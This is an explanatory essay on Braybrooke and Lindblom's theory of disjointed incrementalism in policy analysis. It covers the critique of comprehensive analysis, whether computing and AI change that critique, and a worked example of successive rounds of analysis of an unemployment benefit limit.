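# Disjointed Incrementalism: How Policy Analysts Reason and How Their Work Is Organised

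## What is disjointed incrementalism, and what was it proposed against?

Disjointed incrementalism is a way of analysing public policy that David Braybrooke and Charles Lindblom named in *A Strategy of Decision* (1963). Analysts who work this way compare a few options that differ slightly from the current policy. They leave out many consequences and values, and return to the problem later to correct their mistakes. People in other offices, with other interests, study the same problem, and Braybrooke and Lindblom expected them to attend to much of what any one analyst had left out. Braybrooke and Lindblom were partly describing how capable people already dealt with complicated public problems, and partly defending that practice.

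Policy analysis here means working out what public policies would do and which of them to prefer. Finance ministry officials, academic economists, trade union research offices and legislators preparing for committee votes all do it. Part of the job is factual, such as predicting what would happen to rents if a city lifted its rent controls, and part is evaluative, such as judging whether that would be better than what the city has now.

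### The comprehensive method

Braybrooke and Lindblom set their strategy against a picture of rational choice that most people find obvious. Decide what you want, find out what you could do, work out where each course would lead, and take the best one. For a government the picture becomes a procedure:

1. Identify every value that the policy might affect, and rank or weight these values so that a gain in one offsets a known amount of loss in another.
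2. List all the policies that could serve those values.
3. Predict the important consequences of each policy, with the help of the best available theory.
4. Choose the policy whose consequences score highest on the ranking from the first step.

In *The Science of "Muddling" Through*, Lindblom (1959) called the comprehensive method the "root" method, because the analyst starts from fundamentals every time. He called his own alternative the "branch" method, because it builds outward from existing policy. In the 1963 book, the root method was renamed "synoptic", from the Greek for seeing a thing whole.

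*Decision-Making in Taxation and Expenditures* (Lindblom, 1961) offers evidence from the literature on the United States federal budget that people held this four-step ideal of total knowledge. Drawing on a 1955 study by the economist Arthur Smithies, Lindblom listed eleven norms that he expected economists to accept. These included that governments should define their objectives as clearly as possible, hold back final spending decisions until they can consider every claim on the budget, and coordinate taxes with spending, and that the legislature should review the budget as a whole. Lindblom found a few general principles behind the norms, among them a comprehensive overview of the relevant factors, clear social objectives, explicit choice of means to ends, and a single decision process for matters that depend heavily on one another.

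Congress did very little of this. The committees that authorised programmes worked more or less separately from those that appropriated the money. Subcommittees took the budget in segments and often got drawn into details, and Congress then passed a series of separate appropriations bills. Most readers saw these practices as faults. Lindblom complained that nobody had shown they were faults by looking at their effects. The critics had started from a model of how a rational person solves a problem and noticed that Congress did not resemble it. He suspected that the model came from experience with small problems and might not apply to something the size of a government. His argument usefully shifts the burden of proof, but it leaves open whether Congress was budgeting well.

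The comprehensive method was more a standard than a practice. Its defenders could agree that no agency had ever carried out all four steps and still hold that agencies did better the closer they came to doing so. Braybrooke and Lindblom rejected that second claim, arguing that shortages of knowledge, thinking capacity and agreed values make the method a poor goal.

### An administrator and inflation

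The opening of the 1959 article, in which Lindblom imagines an administrator who has to form a policy on inflation, is still the easiest introduction to the contrast.

Suppose first that he follows the comprehensive method. He lists the values at stake in order of importance, perhaps jobs for all who want them, then a fair return for business, the safety of small savers' money and the avoidance of a crash in share prices. To rate possible outcomes against this list, he needs to know what the members of society care about and how much of each value they would give up for more of another, such as how many jobs they would trade for the safety of small savings. Then he sets out all the possible policies, including strict central control with no prices or markets and the removal of every public control. He has no experience of such economies, so he relies on the general theory of prices to guess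 how they would behave. Finally he picks the policy that yields the most of what he values.

Now suppose he works the other way. He takes one fairly simple goal, keeping prices level, and lets a few others, such as full employment, complicate it. He ignores most other social values and does not rank even the few he considers, as he would admit if pressed. He thinks of a small number of policies, most of them familiar from earlier controversies. He knows of no theory precise enough to compare them, so he looks at what happened when governments took similar small steps before. He then chooses between one option that offers steadier prices with some risk of unemployment and another that offers less steady prices with a smaller risk. That choice settles how much price stability he is willing to trade for jobs, which he never decided in the abstract. He expects the policy to work only partly,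 and he expects to repeat the process as conditions change.

The second administrator differs from the first in more than the size of the steps. *"Muddling Through"?*, a University of Utah teaching page that summarises the article, lists five contrasts, and the oddest is in the test of a good policy. Under the comprehensive method, a policy is good if it is the best means to the ends the analyst started with, while the usual test under the branch method is whether analysts agree on the policy, even if they cannot agree on what it is for.

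The story shows that the second administrator's behaviour is recognisable and has some order to it, and that the first administrator's task is enormous. It does not show that the second administrator gets better results. Whether his omissions do harm depends on things outside the story, above all whether he actually returns to the problem and whether anyone else is attending to the values he ignored.

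### What the name means

An incremental change in policy is a small departure from the policy in force, though "small" is a matter of degree. An analyst who thinks in increments asks what would follow from extending free prescriptions to one more group of patients, rather than what the ideal health service would look like. "Disjointed" describes how the work is spread among analysts, and does not mean that any one analyst's reasoning is incoherent. A city's housing department, a tenants' association, a developers' lobby and a university economist may all analyse the same housing shortage, but nobody assigns them their parts or assembles the results, and their work overlaps and leaves gaps. Disjointed incrementalism is therefore a set of simplifications that support one another (Braybrooke and Lindblom distinguish eight features), spread over many analysts with no central plan. Any coordination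 comes from partisan mutual adjustment, in which decision-makers with different aims respond to one another without a coordinator.

### The authors and the texts

Lindblom (1917–2018) trained as an economist at the University of Chicago and spent his career at Yale, where he became a professor of both economics and political science. According to *Assessing incrementalism*, a reappraisal of the theory some fifty years after the 1959 article, he used the market as a template: many people respond to prices, and the result is broadly satisfactory although no one planned it. The parallel with many uncoordinated analysts is clear.

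Braybrooke (1924–2013) was a philosopher with a doctorate from Cornell. Yale, where he was teaching, denied him tenure at the same time as he won a Guggenheim Fellowship, according to *David Braybrooke 1924–2013*, an obituary from the Canadian Association of University Teachers. He left for Dalhousie University in Nova Scotia in 1963, the year the book came out, and later held a chair in government and philosophy at the University of Texas.

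Lindblom and the political scientist Robert Dahl had already defined incrementalism in *Politics, Economics, and Welfare* (1953), as one of several techniques for coping with problems too complicated to calculate. Under their definition, which *Assessing incrementalism* reproduces, the method compares existing reality with closely related alternatives that involve small adjustments. Readers tend to forget that it also allows larger adjustments if their consequences are about as well known as those of present policy. An option was suitable if people could predict its effects, which was usually true of small changes. Copying a neighbouring country's long-established pension system might therefore qualify, even if it meant a big change at home. Dahl and Lindblom also claimed that small changes are easier to reverse, let superiors keep better control of an organisation, and give the electorate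 a clearer choice.

Lindblom's "Policy Analysis" (1958) presented the argument to economists in the *American Economic Review*. His 1959 article, the version most people know, presented it to administrators in the *Public Administration Review*. Bendor's *Incrementalism* (2015), an anniversary essay for the same journal, counted more than 40 anthologies that had reprinted the 1959 article and 8,431 Google Scholar citations as of March 2014. The article called the method "successive limited comparisons". Gregory, writing on Lindblom's place in the study of policy making, associates "disjointed incrementalism" with the 1963 book. Later writers use "disjointed incrementalism" for both.

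Froman (1964), in *A Strategy of Decision*, reviewed the book for political scientists, and Tinbergen (1964), in *A strategy of decision*, reviewed it for economists. C. West Churchman reviewed it in *The Analyst's Bookshelf*, the column he shared with Morgenthaler and Rinehart in *Operations Research*. The publisher still advertises the book with a line from the *American Political Science Review*, which credited it with "a new definition of what it means to be rational". RAND's *A Strategy for Decision* commended the book for illuminating the rationale of real-world decision-making, which is notable because RAND did a great deal to develop formal methods of analysis for government. A paperback followed in 1970 and a Portuguese translation in 1972, according to *David Braybrooke's Publications*.

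Readers have disagreed ever since about what kind of claim these texts make. *Assessing incrementalism* finds two claims in the 1959 article, that practitioners do work by small comparisons and that doing so has benefits. Bendor emphasizes the advice, arguing that almost everything Lindblom wrote between 1958 and 1963 was applied theory, meant to help people solve complex problems, and that scholars who treated it as something else misunderstood it. Both claims are in the texts, but evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the other, since a common way of working may be a bad one.

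### The distinctions of 1979

Lindblom returned to the subject in "Still Muddling, Not Yet Through", twenty years after his famous article. By then people used "incrementalism" loosely for almost anything modest or gradual in government, and he remarked that he had never understood why it had "come to so prominent a place in the policy-making literature". The new article was most useful for distinguishing several meanings that his earlier work had blurred.

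Lindblom first separated politics from analysis. Incremental politics is political change by small steps, however anyone analysed it. This too is a matter of degree, which Lindblom illustrated with banking. A central bank takes a very small step when it raises or lowers its discount rate, the rate at which it lends to commercial banks. The original decision to use the discount rate as an instrument of control was a somewhat larger step, and the creation of the Federal Reserve System was larger again. Abolishing money would not be incremental at all. A quick succession of small steps can change a country more than a big reform that comes once in a generation.

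Incremental analysis is a way of thinking about policy, while incremental politics is changing policy in small steps, and either can occur without the other. A ministry might spend three years on an exhaustive study of pensions, only for the legislature to pass one minor clause of its proposals. The politics would then be incremental even though the analysis was meant to be comprehensive. A government in a banking crisis might nationalise half the sector over a weekend after comparing two or three options, making a drastic change after very limited analysis.

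Lindblom distinguished three kinds of analysis, each broader than the last. Simple incremental analysis considers only options that differ slightly from present policy. An economist who compares income tax rates of 20, 21 and 22 per cent is doing this, even if she uses an enormous model to trace every consequence of each rate. Disjointed incrementalism combines simple incremental analysis with other simplifications. Analysts consider few options and few consequences, attend more to ills than to ideals, adjust their goals as the options become clearer, and make repeated attempts, with the work spread over many partisan participants. Strategic analysis covers any analysis that relies on a deliberately chosen set of simplifications, of which disjointed incrementalism is one. A health department that pilots an entirely new kind of clinic in three towns, with a plan for what it will measure and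 when it will stop, is doing strategic analysis, even though the clinic may be nothing like present policy.

In 1979, Lindblom contrasted the comprehensive method with strategic analysis. He argued that nobody ever completes a comprehensive analysis, so every analyst leaves things out, and the practical choice is whether to do so deliberately or by accident. This position is easier to defend than the one most readers took from the 1959 article, because it does not require the options to be small. But Atkinson (2011) notes in *Lindblom's lament* that Lindblom never abandoned the narrower, incremental account of decision-making, even as he grew gloomier about the quality of public inquiry.

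These distinctions affect both what counts as evidence and which objections apply. If a department's budget changes by two or three per cent a year for decades, that shows incremental politics, but not that analysts used disjointed incrementalism. A legal formula could produce the same pattern, as could a deadlock between parties that each had a sweeping plan. The objection that small comparisons will miss a much better policy very different from the present one applies most directly to simple incremental analysis. It applies to disjointed incrementalism to the extent that repeated attempts and rival analysts fail to make up for the narrow view, and it may not apply to strategic analysis at all.

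## Why did Braybrooke and Lindblom think complete analysis impossible?

Braybrooke and Lindblom wanted to explain why people who cope well with complicated public problems do not use the comprehensive method that theories of decision-making recommend. They argued that nobody can carry this method through on a sizeable problem. Some of their reasons concern the analyst, who has limited mental capacity, information and money. Others concern the problem itself. People disagree about what a policy is for, judgements of fact and value are hard to separate, and the boundaries of the problem shift while the analyst is working on it. A bigger staff or a faster computer can do a lot to ease the analyst's limits, but much less to settle disagreement over what the government should be trying to do.

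### Too many options for one mind

Bounded rationality is Herbert Simon's term for reasoning under limits of knowledge, attention and computing power. Simon, an American social scientist who studied how organisations make decisions, objected that economists imagined a decision-maker with abilities no real one has. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), a paper on artificial intelligence and government agencies, makes the same point about officials, who cannot examine every possible course of action, predict consequences perfectly or hold in mind the whole system they govern. Lindblom shared this premise, and complained in his 1961 chapter that formal decision theory had almost never allowed for the possibility that a problem might be too complex for the people solving it.

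The work of a complete analysis grows quickly as policy instruments are added. Suppose a city has six instruments for dealing with traffic, such as a congestion charge, bus fares and the price of parking, and each has five possible settings. If the settings can be combined freely, there are 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 15,625 combinations. An analyst who cares about ten consequences, such as journey times, air quality and shop takings, needs 156,250 predictions. At an hour each, that is about 78 years of work for one person. If she considers only moving one instrument by one step from its current setting, she has at most 12 options, because each of the six can go up or down. These require 120 predictions, which take her three weeks. A seventh instrument would increase the number of combinations to 78,125 and the number of one-step options to 14.

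The analyst needs all 156,250 predictions only if every instrument may alter the effect of every other. If the instruments worked independently, so that raising parking charges cleaned the air by the same amount whatever the bus fare, she could estimate the effects of each setting once and add them up. Thirty settings with ten consequences each make 300 predictions, less than two months' work. Traffic instruments do interact to some extent, since expensive parking probably moves more people out of their cars when buses are cheap. The difficulty of a complete analysis therefore depends less on how many parts a problem has than on how much they interact.

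Lindblom's real example was the federal budget, then about $70 billion. The budget document ran to 2,000 pages and the printed committee hearings to many thousands more, and someone who had mastered all of it would still need to know a great deal about government, the economy and the wishes of the citizens. Lindblom doubted that any person or committee could make the thousands of comparisons needed for an overview. Congress still managed to agree on budgets, which he attributed less to careful scrutiny than to shared ideology, shared prejudice or even shared ignorance, when everyone overlooked the issues that might have divided them.

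He had no study to back this up, though he thought research could easily document it and said he would like to see that done. The page count makes it very likely that nobody compared everything with everything else, but we can't tell from it how many of the missing comparisons would have changed a decision.

Lindblom saw a parallel in private life, where people decide whether to marry, what work to do and how many children to have after weighing a few considerations, or drift into these things. He saw no evidence that they would always choose better by attempting a full survey, and said he had not attempted one himself.

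Lindblom quoted at length the RAND economist Charles Hitch on the limits of operations research, the use of mathematical models to plan operations. Hitch called it "the art of suboptimizing", meaning that it solves lower-level problems well. He judged that with each higher level of decision, the difficulties grow and the analysts' special competence shrinks by an order of magnitude. He thought a simple model could capture most of what matters in controlling traffic on the George Washington Bridge, but that the share of the relevant reality any such model could represent in a major foreign-policy decision was "almost trivial". Hitch was generalising from experience, so the order of magnitude is a figure of speech, but he made his living from these methods and had no obvious reason to understate their value.

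### Dividing the work

Lindblom thought that dividing a task too big for one mind among several people helps, and that without this even the small federal budgets of earlier decades would have been beyond anyone's grasp. But he argued that division extends the limits of analysis without removing them. He gave five reasons, citing Ely Devons's *Planning in Practice* (1950), a book about planning aircraft production in wartime Britain.

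Braybrooke and Lindblom thought that dividing a problem among subordinates would not make complete analysis possible. Someone at the top must keep coordinating the parts, and must also handle the elements that are too interdependent to assign to any subdivision. Changing conditions create new connections between the parts, so a division that was sensible at first becomes outdated. Subordinates distort the facts they report, often on purpose. Subdivisions also develop goals of their own. Lindblom thought that appropriations subcommittees in Congress took a narrow view of the budget partly because they lacked a strong central committee, but largely because any subcommittee develops its own attitudes.

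In the traffic example, if a parking office studies three of the instruments and a transport office studies the other three, each has 125 combinations to consider, for a total of 250 instead of 15,625. The saving comes from ignoring how the parking office's choices alter the effects of the transport office's choices. If those interactions are slight, the city loses almost nothing by ignoring them, and a staff that divides the work well may be able to carry out a comprehensive analysis. If they are strong, someone has to account for them, and that person faces something close to the original problem. Lindblom's argument is convincing for the federal budget, in which spending on almost anything competes with spending on everything else. It is less convincing for the many smaller problems that can be divided into nearly independent parts.

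Disjointed incrementalism has no central coordinator, so it avoids the problems a coordinator would face, but it must still handle the interactions somehow.

### Information and its price

Even an analyst with unlimited mental capacity would need facts. Calo (2022), in *Modeling Through*, discusses Lindblom alongside the economist Friedrich Hayek, who attacked central economic planning in 1945. Hayek conceded that a well-chosen group of experts might have the best scientific knowledge available, but argued that they still wouldn't know the constantly changing local conditions or the preferences of everyone in the economy.

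When nobody has tried a policy before, some of the information needed to analyse it does not exist yet. Nobody knows how many drivers would take the bus under a congestion charge twice as high as any city has set, and the drivers themselves may not know what they would do until they have to pay it.

Other facts can be gathered, but surveys cost money, forecasting takes skilled people away from other work, and the existing policy continues to do whatever harm it does during the study. The comprehensive method has no rule for when to stop. To decide that comprehensively, an analyst would have to estimate what further study would reveal and how much the answer was worth. Making that estimate would itself require time and money, and she would have to decide how much of each to devote to it. In practice, she stops when she reaches a deadline or has a hunch that she has done enough.

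The cost of complete analysis is a weaker objection than impossibility, because it shows only that the analysis isn't worth doing. The city could hire 78 analysts for a year to make all 156,250 predictions, but most people would say a traffic plan isn't worth that much. I suspect that for many governments, analysis stops being worth the money long before it exceeds human mental ability.

### Whose values, and in what order

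The comprehensive method begins with a ranking of values. Lindblom argued that officials usually cannot get this ranking by adopting whatever objectives the majority prefers. Elections cover many issues at once, so people who voted for the winner may have disliked his foreign policy, and nobody can infer a mandate for it from the result. Most policy choices, including nearly all budgetary ones, never come up in a campaign. Citizens also do not fully accept majority rule even in principle, because they differ over how much extra weight to give to strong feelings or special circumstances. For example, the United States has let only certain categories of farmer vote on some farm policies, and its constitution does not give citizens equal representation in the Senate.

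Opinion surveys could solve part of this problem, because a city can ask its residents directly about parking without waiting for an election decided by that issue. But if a survey finds 60 per cent in favour of a charge, the official must still weigh that majority's mild preference against the livelihood of a few shopkeepers.

Even with a clear mandate, an official using the comprehensive method would have to settle ends before looking at means. Lindblom pointed out that one person's means is often another's end. Some voters want lower taxes for their own sake and others want them only as a way to full employment, but both groups can vote for the same tax cut. If they first had to agree on whether lower taxes were an end or a means, they would face an insoluble calculation and perhaps a political crisis. People also find out what they value partly by looking at particular policies, as the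 administrator with the inflation problem did.

This objection applies more to the order of the steps than to completeness. A comprehensive analyst could draft a ranking of values, study the options, revise the ranking and repeat the process. She would no longer be following the method as Lindblom described it in 1959, but she could still hope to cover every value and option eventually.

### Problems with moving edges

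To list all the consequences of a policy, an analyst has to know where the problem ends. Lindblom gave examples where this is hard to decide. Farm spending that leads farmers to leave the land speeds up the growth of cities, which may in the very long run affect how families hold together. An agriculture department that traced every effect of its policy would therefore end up studying family life. Generous medical care for veterans may influence whether a country adopts public medicine for everyone, and military purchasing may concentrate industry in fewer firms.

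The edges of a problem also shift over time. Twenty years ago a city could set its parking policy without considering the electricity network. Once residents want to charge their cars at the kerb, the city has to consider the two together. A list of consequences that was complete when the analyst began may therefore be out of date by the time she finishes. A longer study does not solve this, because it leaves more time for things to change.

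An analyst who drops remote consequences because most of them are small probably loses little by it most of the time. But she is relying on a rough judgement about what matters, made without the analysis that would justify it, as Lindblom thought everyone did.

### Can an unreachable ideal still guide?

A defender of the comprehensive method can accept all of this and still argue that analysts should aim at completeness, since many useful goals are out of reach. A road safety agency that aims for no deaths will never get there, but it may well do better for trying.

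Lindblom had met this argument by 1961, when he remarked that some people seemed to be encouraged by the gap between norm and practice, as if only impossible norms could remain useful. He answered that analysts should use the conventional methods where the methods' limits permit and something else where they do not, though he admitted that this depended on an alternative existing. He also warned that straining people's limited capacities further might make decisions worse.

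Lindblom went further in his 1979 article, arguing that an ideal is no help if striving for it brings nobody any closer. He compared this to people trying to fly by flapping their arms. Flapping harder gets them no nearer to flying, and they need a different approach, such as building an aeroplane.

The traffic example also supports his preference for deliberate omissions over accidental ones. An analyst with three weeks who tries to work through all 15,625 combinations will finish 12, fewer than one in a thousand, and which 12 will depend on where she happened to start. She would do better to choose her 12 on purpose. But this argument doesn't show that they should be the 12 nearest to present policy. Choosing 12 widely scattered plans, to find out whether any region far from present policy looks promising, would be just as deliberate.

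The reply is much weaker against someone who only wants the next study to be more complete than the last. The flying analogy doesn't fit her case, because studying more plans may well turn up a better one, while flapping harder never produces flight. If she considers moving either one or two instruments by a step, she has 72 options instead of 12, needs 720 predictions, and finishes in 18 weeks. Wanting this larger study seems sensible.

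Lindblom's side can still reply to her that a more complete analysis is not always a better one, whereas each death that a road safety agency prevents is a gain, however many remain. A study of a dam that counts all the jobs the dam would create, but none of the jobs it would destroy downstream, covers more than a study that ignores employment, and may give a worse answer. The ideal of completeness also doesn't help her decide what to add. With 18 weeks she could examine 72 options for ten consequences each, or 12 options for sixty consequences each. Both come to 720 predictions, and both are more complete than what she had before. To choose between them, she has to judge where the important omissions are.

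That is a good reason not to judge an analysis by how much it covers, but it doesn't justify refusing her the 18 weeks. Once Lindblom had widened his case to include strategic analysis, he and this more moderate critic may have had little left to disagree about.

### Has computing overtaken the argument?

Around the fiftieth anniversary of Lindblom's 1959 article, critics in public administration argued that more rigorous analysis was both possible and desirable, because later analysts had the computing power to attempt a comprehensive study, which Lindblom's analysts had lacked. This argument still allows for small steps. A society is a complex system whose behaviour is hard to foresee, so a government may have to introduce even a thoroughly analysed policy bit by bit. Lindblom's own separation of incremental analysis from incremental politics leaves room for combining thorough analysis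 with gradual change.

Calo argues at length that policymakers can now model instead of muddle. His main example is weather forecasting. Physicists worked out many of the equations around the turn of the twentieth century, and forecasts improved as computers and networks let forecasters use billions of observations from sensors, balloons and satellites. Calo asks why governments should not model policy in the same way, especially where a statute already requires them to assess a rule's impact in advance. He argues that muddling also does harm, because waiting for unintended consequences to appear "makes guinea pigs out of our citizenry". In 2022 he found that American agencies mostly used machine learning to do their existing tasks faster, and that cost-benefit analysis rarely went beyond the spreadsheet.

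The argument seriously weakens the premise about limited minds. Given a working model of the city's traffic, a laptop can run 15,625 combinations quickly, and software can now read a 2,000-page budget in minutes. Lindblom's doubt that any man or committee could master such a document is therefore now weak evidence that complete analysis is impossible.

A working model is harder to get. Weather is in some ways easier to model than policy, because forecasters learn within days whether they were right and their forecasts don't change the weather. People do respond to policies, sometimes by abandoning the behaviour the modeller relied on. An analyst modelling an untried congestion charge also needs numbers to put into the model, and so still faces the problem of missing information, though with better tools for using what is available.

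Calo himself worries about officials trusting such models. Models can be brittle, people defer to machines too readily, and a numerical output can hide a value judgement that nobody then questions. He cites an automated system in Arkansas that cut the home care of a disabled man whose foot had been amputated, on the ground that he no longer had foot problems. The case shows that a consistent calculation can rest on an absurd premise. But Calo distinguishes crude software that decides by itself from sophisticated models that inform a human decision, so the case is little evidence of what a good model could do.

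Computing helps least with disagreement over values. Even after the laptop has scored all 15,625 traffic plans on ten consequences, there is no best plan until somebody decides how many minutes of journey time a given improvement in air quality is worth. The laptop can discard any plan that another beats on every consequence, and it can show how the best plan changes with the weights given to the consequences. Lindblom's administrator had neither of these considerable aids. But with ten consequences, many plans usually remain, and people who disagreed about the weights can still disagree.

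Two recent papers divide the question similarly. *Deciding how to respond* (2025), which proposes a framework for AI policymaking, cites Lindblom as an early critic of treating policymaking as a technical project. It argues that technical methods are limited when a problem is ambiguous or contested, or when a policy's effects are hard to determine in the short to medium term, and it counts AI regulation among such problems. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026) starts from Simon instead of Lindblom. It argues that AI may relax some constraints on decision-makers while leaving them to specify objectives and evaluate evidence. It concludes that deciding what deserves attention becomes relatively more important as analysis gets easier, and presents this as an inference from theory.

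*Administrative Decision-Making with Generative AI* (2026) calls the limits of the tools themselves "epistemic boundedness". Its remedies include having the software draw on retrieved documents and setting up formal procedures for verifying its output. If officials do the verifying, they take back some of the work the software saved, and their time and attention are limited.

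## How does an analyst reason when using the strategy?

An analyst who can't study everything has to decide what to leave out. Braybrooke and Lindblom described eight features of how capable analysts do this: margin-dependent choice, few options, few consequences, adjustment of objectives to policies, reconstructive treatment of data, serial analysis, remedial orientation, and social fragmentation of analysis. Each saves the analyst some work but exposes her to some kind of mistake.

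Imagine an analyst in an employment ministry. Her country pays unemployed people £200 a week for up to 26 weeks, and the minister has asked her whether to change that limit.

### Small differences, few options, few consequences

Margin-dependent choice means judging policies by how they differ from each other and from the policy in force. The analyst asks what would happen if the benefit lasted 28 weeks instead of 26, and doesn't try to judge how good a country with a 28-week benefit would be. She can ignore whatever is the same under both limits, including the weekly rate, the rules on who qualifies and the cost of the first 26 weeks. She therefore doesn't need a social welfare function, a rule that ranks every possible state of society by how good it is. The danger is that she never examines what her options have in common, so she could fail to notice if £200 a week were too little to live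 on.

In principle she could compare very different policies in the same way, but the list of differences would be long. If the choice were between a 26-week benefit and none, she would have to consider how people choose jobs, how much they save and how much their relatives support them.

She also considers few options, in this case limits of 24, 26, 28 and 30 weeks. Lindblom wrote in 1961 that analysts confine themselves to the "politically relevant" options, which typically differ only slightly from existing policies. A large change can sometimes be politically relevant too. In a deep recession, for example, a government might seriously consider paying the benefit for a whole year. With only a few options close to current policy, she has fewer predictions to make, and they are easier because the ministry extended the limit from 24 weeks to 26 four years ago and kept records of what happened.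 But she never considers a very different policy, such as paying employers to hire people who have been out of work for a long time, even if it would do much better.

The analyst ignores many important consequences, even among those that differ between her options. Lindblom called this the most drastic simplification and conceded that it looks shocking, but he argued that all policy analysts do it "and intend to go on doing so". In one of his examples, economists who study whether to make unemployment benefit more generous leave it to psychologists to find out how many claimants would stop looking for work, and only sometimes mention this in their conclusions. Analysts also leave out things they consider important but can't measure, and some of their omissions look arbitrary.

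Some of these omissions are safer than others. If the analyst ignores claimants' motivation because psychologists are studying it, somebody may correct her. But if she ignores the effect on family life because nobody knows how to measure it, other analysts will probably ignore it for the same reason.

### Changing the aim and the problem

An analyst using disjointed incrementalism chooses means to suit her objectives, but she also adjusts her objectives to the available means. Under the comprehensive method, she would settle her objectives first and then look for the best means to them. Suppose she starts out wanting nobody to run out of unemployment benefit before finding work. When she sees what an unlimited benefit would cost, she may settle for reducing the number who do. If someone found a cheap new way of matching people to jobs, she might aim higher again. Lindblom expected decision-makers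 to hold their objectives tentatively and to learn what they valued by pursuing it. He thought that in the long run, policy choices and objectives influence each other equally.

Revising aims along the way saves the analyst from having to settle them before she knows what is achievable. However, a ministry that can revise its aims after the event need never admit failure. If an extension meant to prevent debt fails to do so, officials can say its real purpose was to reduce anxiety. Lindblom partly answered this objection in a footnote, arguing that when the choice of policy itself defines the objectives, a decision's rationality depends mainly on how accurately the decision-maker predicted its outcome. Even if an analyst's aims change, anyone can check her predictions against the outcome if she wrote them down beforehand.

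Reconstructive treatment of data means redefining the problem as facts come in. UMass Lowell's course page for *44.312 Security Management* says this is done to make problems simpler and more manageable with the information at hand. If the analyst found that most of the people who run out of benefit are over 55, she might decide that her problem is about older workers rather than the length of the benefit. She would then want different facts, such as what employers think of older applicants. She therefore doesn't have to define the problem correctly at the start, when she knows least about it.

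An analyst who keeps redefining the problem may drift towards whatever version suits her data or her minister. She may also become unable to compare one year with the next. If the ministry changes its definition of "unemployed" between two studies, nobody will be able to tell whether the first change in policy worked.

### Returning, repairing and sharing the work

In serial analysis, the analyst returns to the same problem repeatedly, as Lindblom's administrator expected to do with inflation. No single attempt has to be right, so the analyst is under much less pressure to study everything before acting.

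But the analyst can correct a mistake only if its effects show up before her next review, somebody looks for them, and the government can undo what it did. According to *Assessing incrementalism*, one of the theory's basic assumptions is that small decisions can be remedied and reversed. A legislature can repeal a two-week extension, though people who were counting on the money will object, but it can't restore a neighbourhood it demolished for a road, even if the road was a small part of the national transport budget.

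Remedial orientation means trying to reduce identified ills rather than reach a defined ideal. For example, an analyst can start from complaints that claimants are falling behind with the rent, without having to describe the perfect welfare state. People who disagree deeply about the ideal may still agree that evictions are bad, and it is usually easier to see that something is wrong than to specify what would be right. But analysts who work this way tend to hear about the ills that somebody is able to report. Claimants with a charity to speak for them will get attention before those who quietly move in with relatives. Analysts can also miss improvements that don't cure any recognised ill. Few people can have complained about the lack of a public library before they had seen one.

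Social fragmentation of analysis differs from the strategy's other features because one analyst cannot practise it. It describes the setting she works in, where the finance ministry, housing charities, employers' associations and university departments also study the benefit. Because they do, she can leave more out of her own analysis. She can help them by publishing her figures and saying plainly what she left out, but she can't ensure that anyone will study it. How far the other analysts make up for her omissions is a large question in itself.

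### Three rounds with an unemployment benefit

The minister asked for advice because housing charities had reported that 12,000 claimants a year fall badly behind with the rent. The analyst assumes that they all ran out of benefit before they found work. About 30,000 people a year run out in this way, so she estimates that 40 per cent of them fall badly behind with the rent.

Records from the last extension show that around this point in a claim, about 1,000 people find work each week. If the limit rose to 28 weeks, she would expect 30,000 people to draw benefit in week 27 and 29,000 in week 28. At £200 each, this would cost £11.8 million a year. She makes the same calculation for the other limits.

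| Limit | Yearly cost compared with now | People who run out | Expected arrears cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 weeks | £12.6m less | 32,000 | 12,800 |
| 26 weeks (now) | no change | 30,000 | 12,000 |
| 28 weeks | £11.8m more | 28,000 | 11,200 |
| 30 weeks | £22.8m more | 26,000 | 10,400 |

The analyst ignores whether a longer benefit would help people find better-paid jobs, how it would affect family life, and whether hotels would close for longer in winter because the state would support their staff. She doesn't study claimants' motivation either, although the figure of 1,000 a week already includes the effect of any drop in motivation after the last extension.

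She recommends 28 weeks. Adding another two weeks would cost slightly less than the first two, at £11 million, and would reduce the number of people running out by the same amount. But the ministry has tried a two-week step before, and the finance ministry will find £12 million more easily than £23 million. She writes down what she expects to happen.

A year later, the cost and the number of people whose benefit ran out are both very close to her forecasts, but there were 11,700 cases of arrears, when she had expected 11,200. The total rises or falls by several hundred in an ordinary year, so the difference doesn't prove much, and she asks the charities when each case began. Of the 11,700 cases, 7,100 began in the first six weeks of a claim and only 4,600 began after the benefit ran out. New claimants wait five weeks for their first payment, and although they eventually get the money for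 those weeks, their rent is due before then.

She had thought the problem was that the benefit was too short, but she now sees that most of the trouble comes from a gap in income at the start. Her objective changes too, from reducing the number of people who run out of benefit to reducing arrears whenever they begin. She compares two new options with leaving things as they are. Extending the limit to 30 weeks would cost another £11 million and prevent about 300 cases, since only about one in six of those who run out falls into arrears at that point. Making the first payment after three weeks instead of five would need extra staff costing £3 million. One regional office already pays that quickly and has 30 per cent fewer early cases. The same reduction nationally would mean about 2,100 fewer cases. She recommends the faster payment and leaves the limit at 28 weeks.

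The following year, early arrears fall from 7,100 to 5,500. The drop of 1,600 is smaller than she predicted but much larger than a longer benefit would have achieved. Then the national audit office, which is not particularly concerned with rent, reports that hurried staff have paid £6 million to people who didn't qualify. She had not thought about errors. The finance ministry also asks what the two extra weeks of benefit have achieved for their £11.8 million. Judged by her new objective, they have achieved about 300 fewer cases of arrears.

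For the third round she considers lengthening the wait to four weeks, or keeping it at three and spending £1 million on checking the riskiest claims. She also considers lowering the limit to 27 weeks. She recommends the checks and the lower limit. Dropping week 28 saves £5.8 million, which pays for the extra staff and the checks. She expects the change to add about 160 cases of arrears.

The policy has moved from a 26-week limit and a five-week wait to a 27-week limit and a three-week wait, although nobody had asked the analyst about the wait. The method deserves some credit for this, but the analysis contained two mistakes. The first was that she did not ask when arrears began before the ministry spent £11.8 million. That information was available from the start, and getting it would not have required a comprehensive study, or even a long one. The second mistake came from revising her objective.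 Some 29,000 people will each lose £200 when week 28 goes, and a count of rent arrears hardly reflects that loss. They may have been spending the money on food, but she may never find out unless someone tells her. If a food charity does, she will have to do a fourth round of analysis.

### Which features need the others

Leaving out important consequences is the feature of the strategy that would most obviously fail by itself. The analyst discovered the five-week wait because she came back to the problem after her first recommendation. She discovered the payment errors that followed her second because the audit office was looking at something else. Otherwise, both would have continued. The features support one another mainly because an analyst can reasonably leave things out if she will return to the problem and other people are studying it too. But neither her return nor their work protects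 against a harm that develops slowly and unnoticed. If long spells without work affect claimants' children twenty years later, annual reviews won't show it, and there may be no organisation looking for it.

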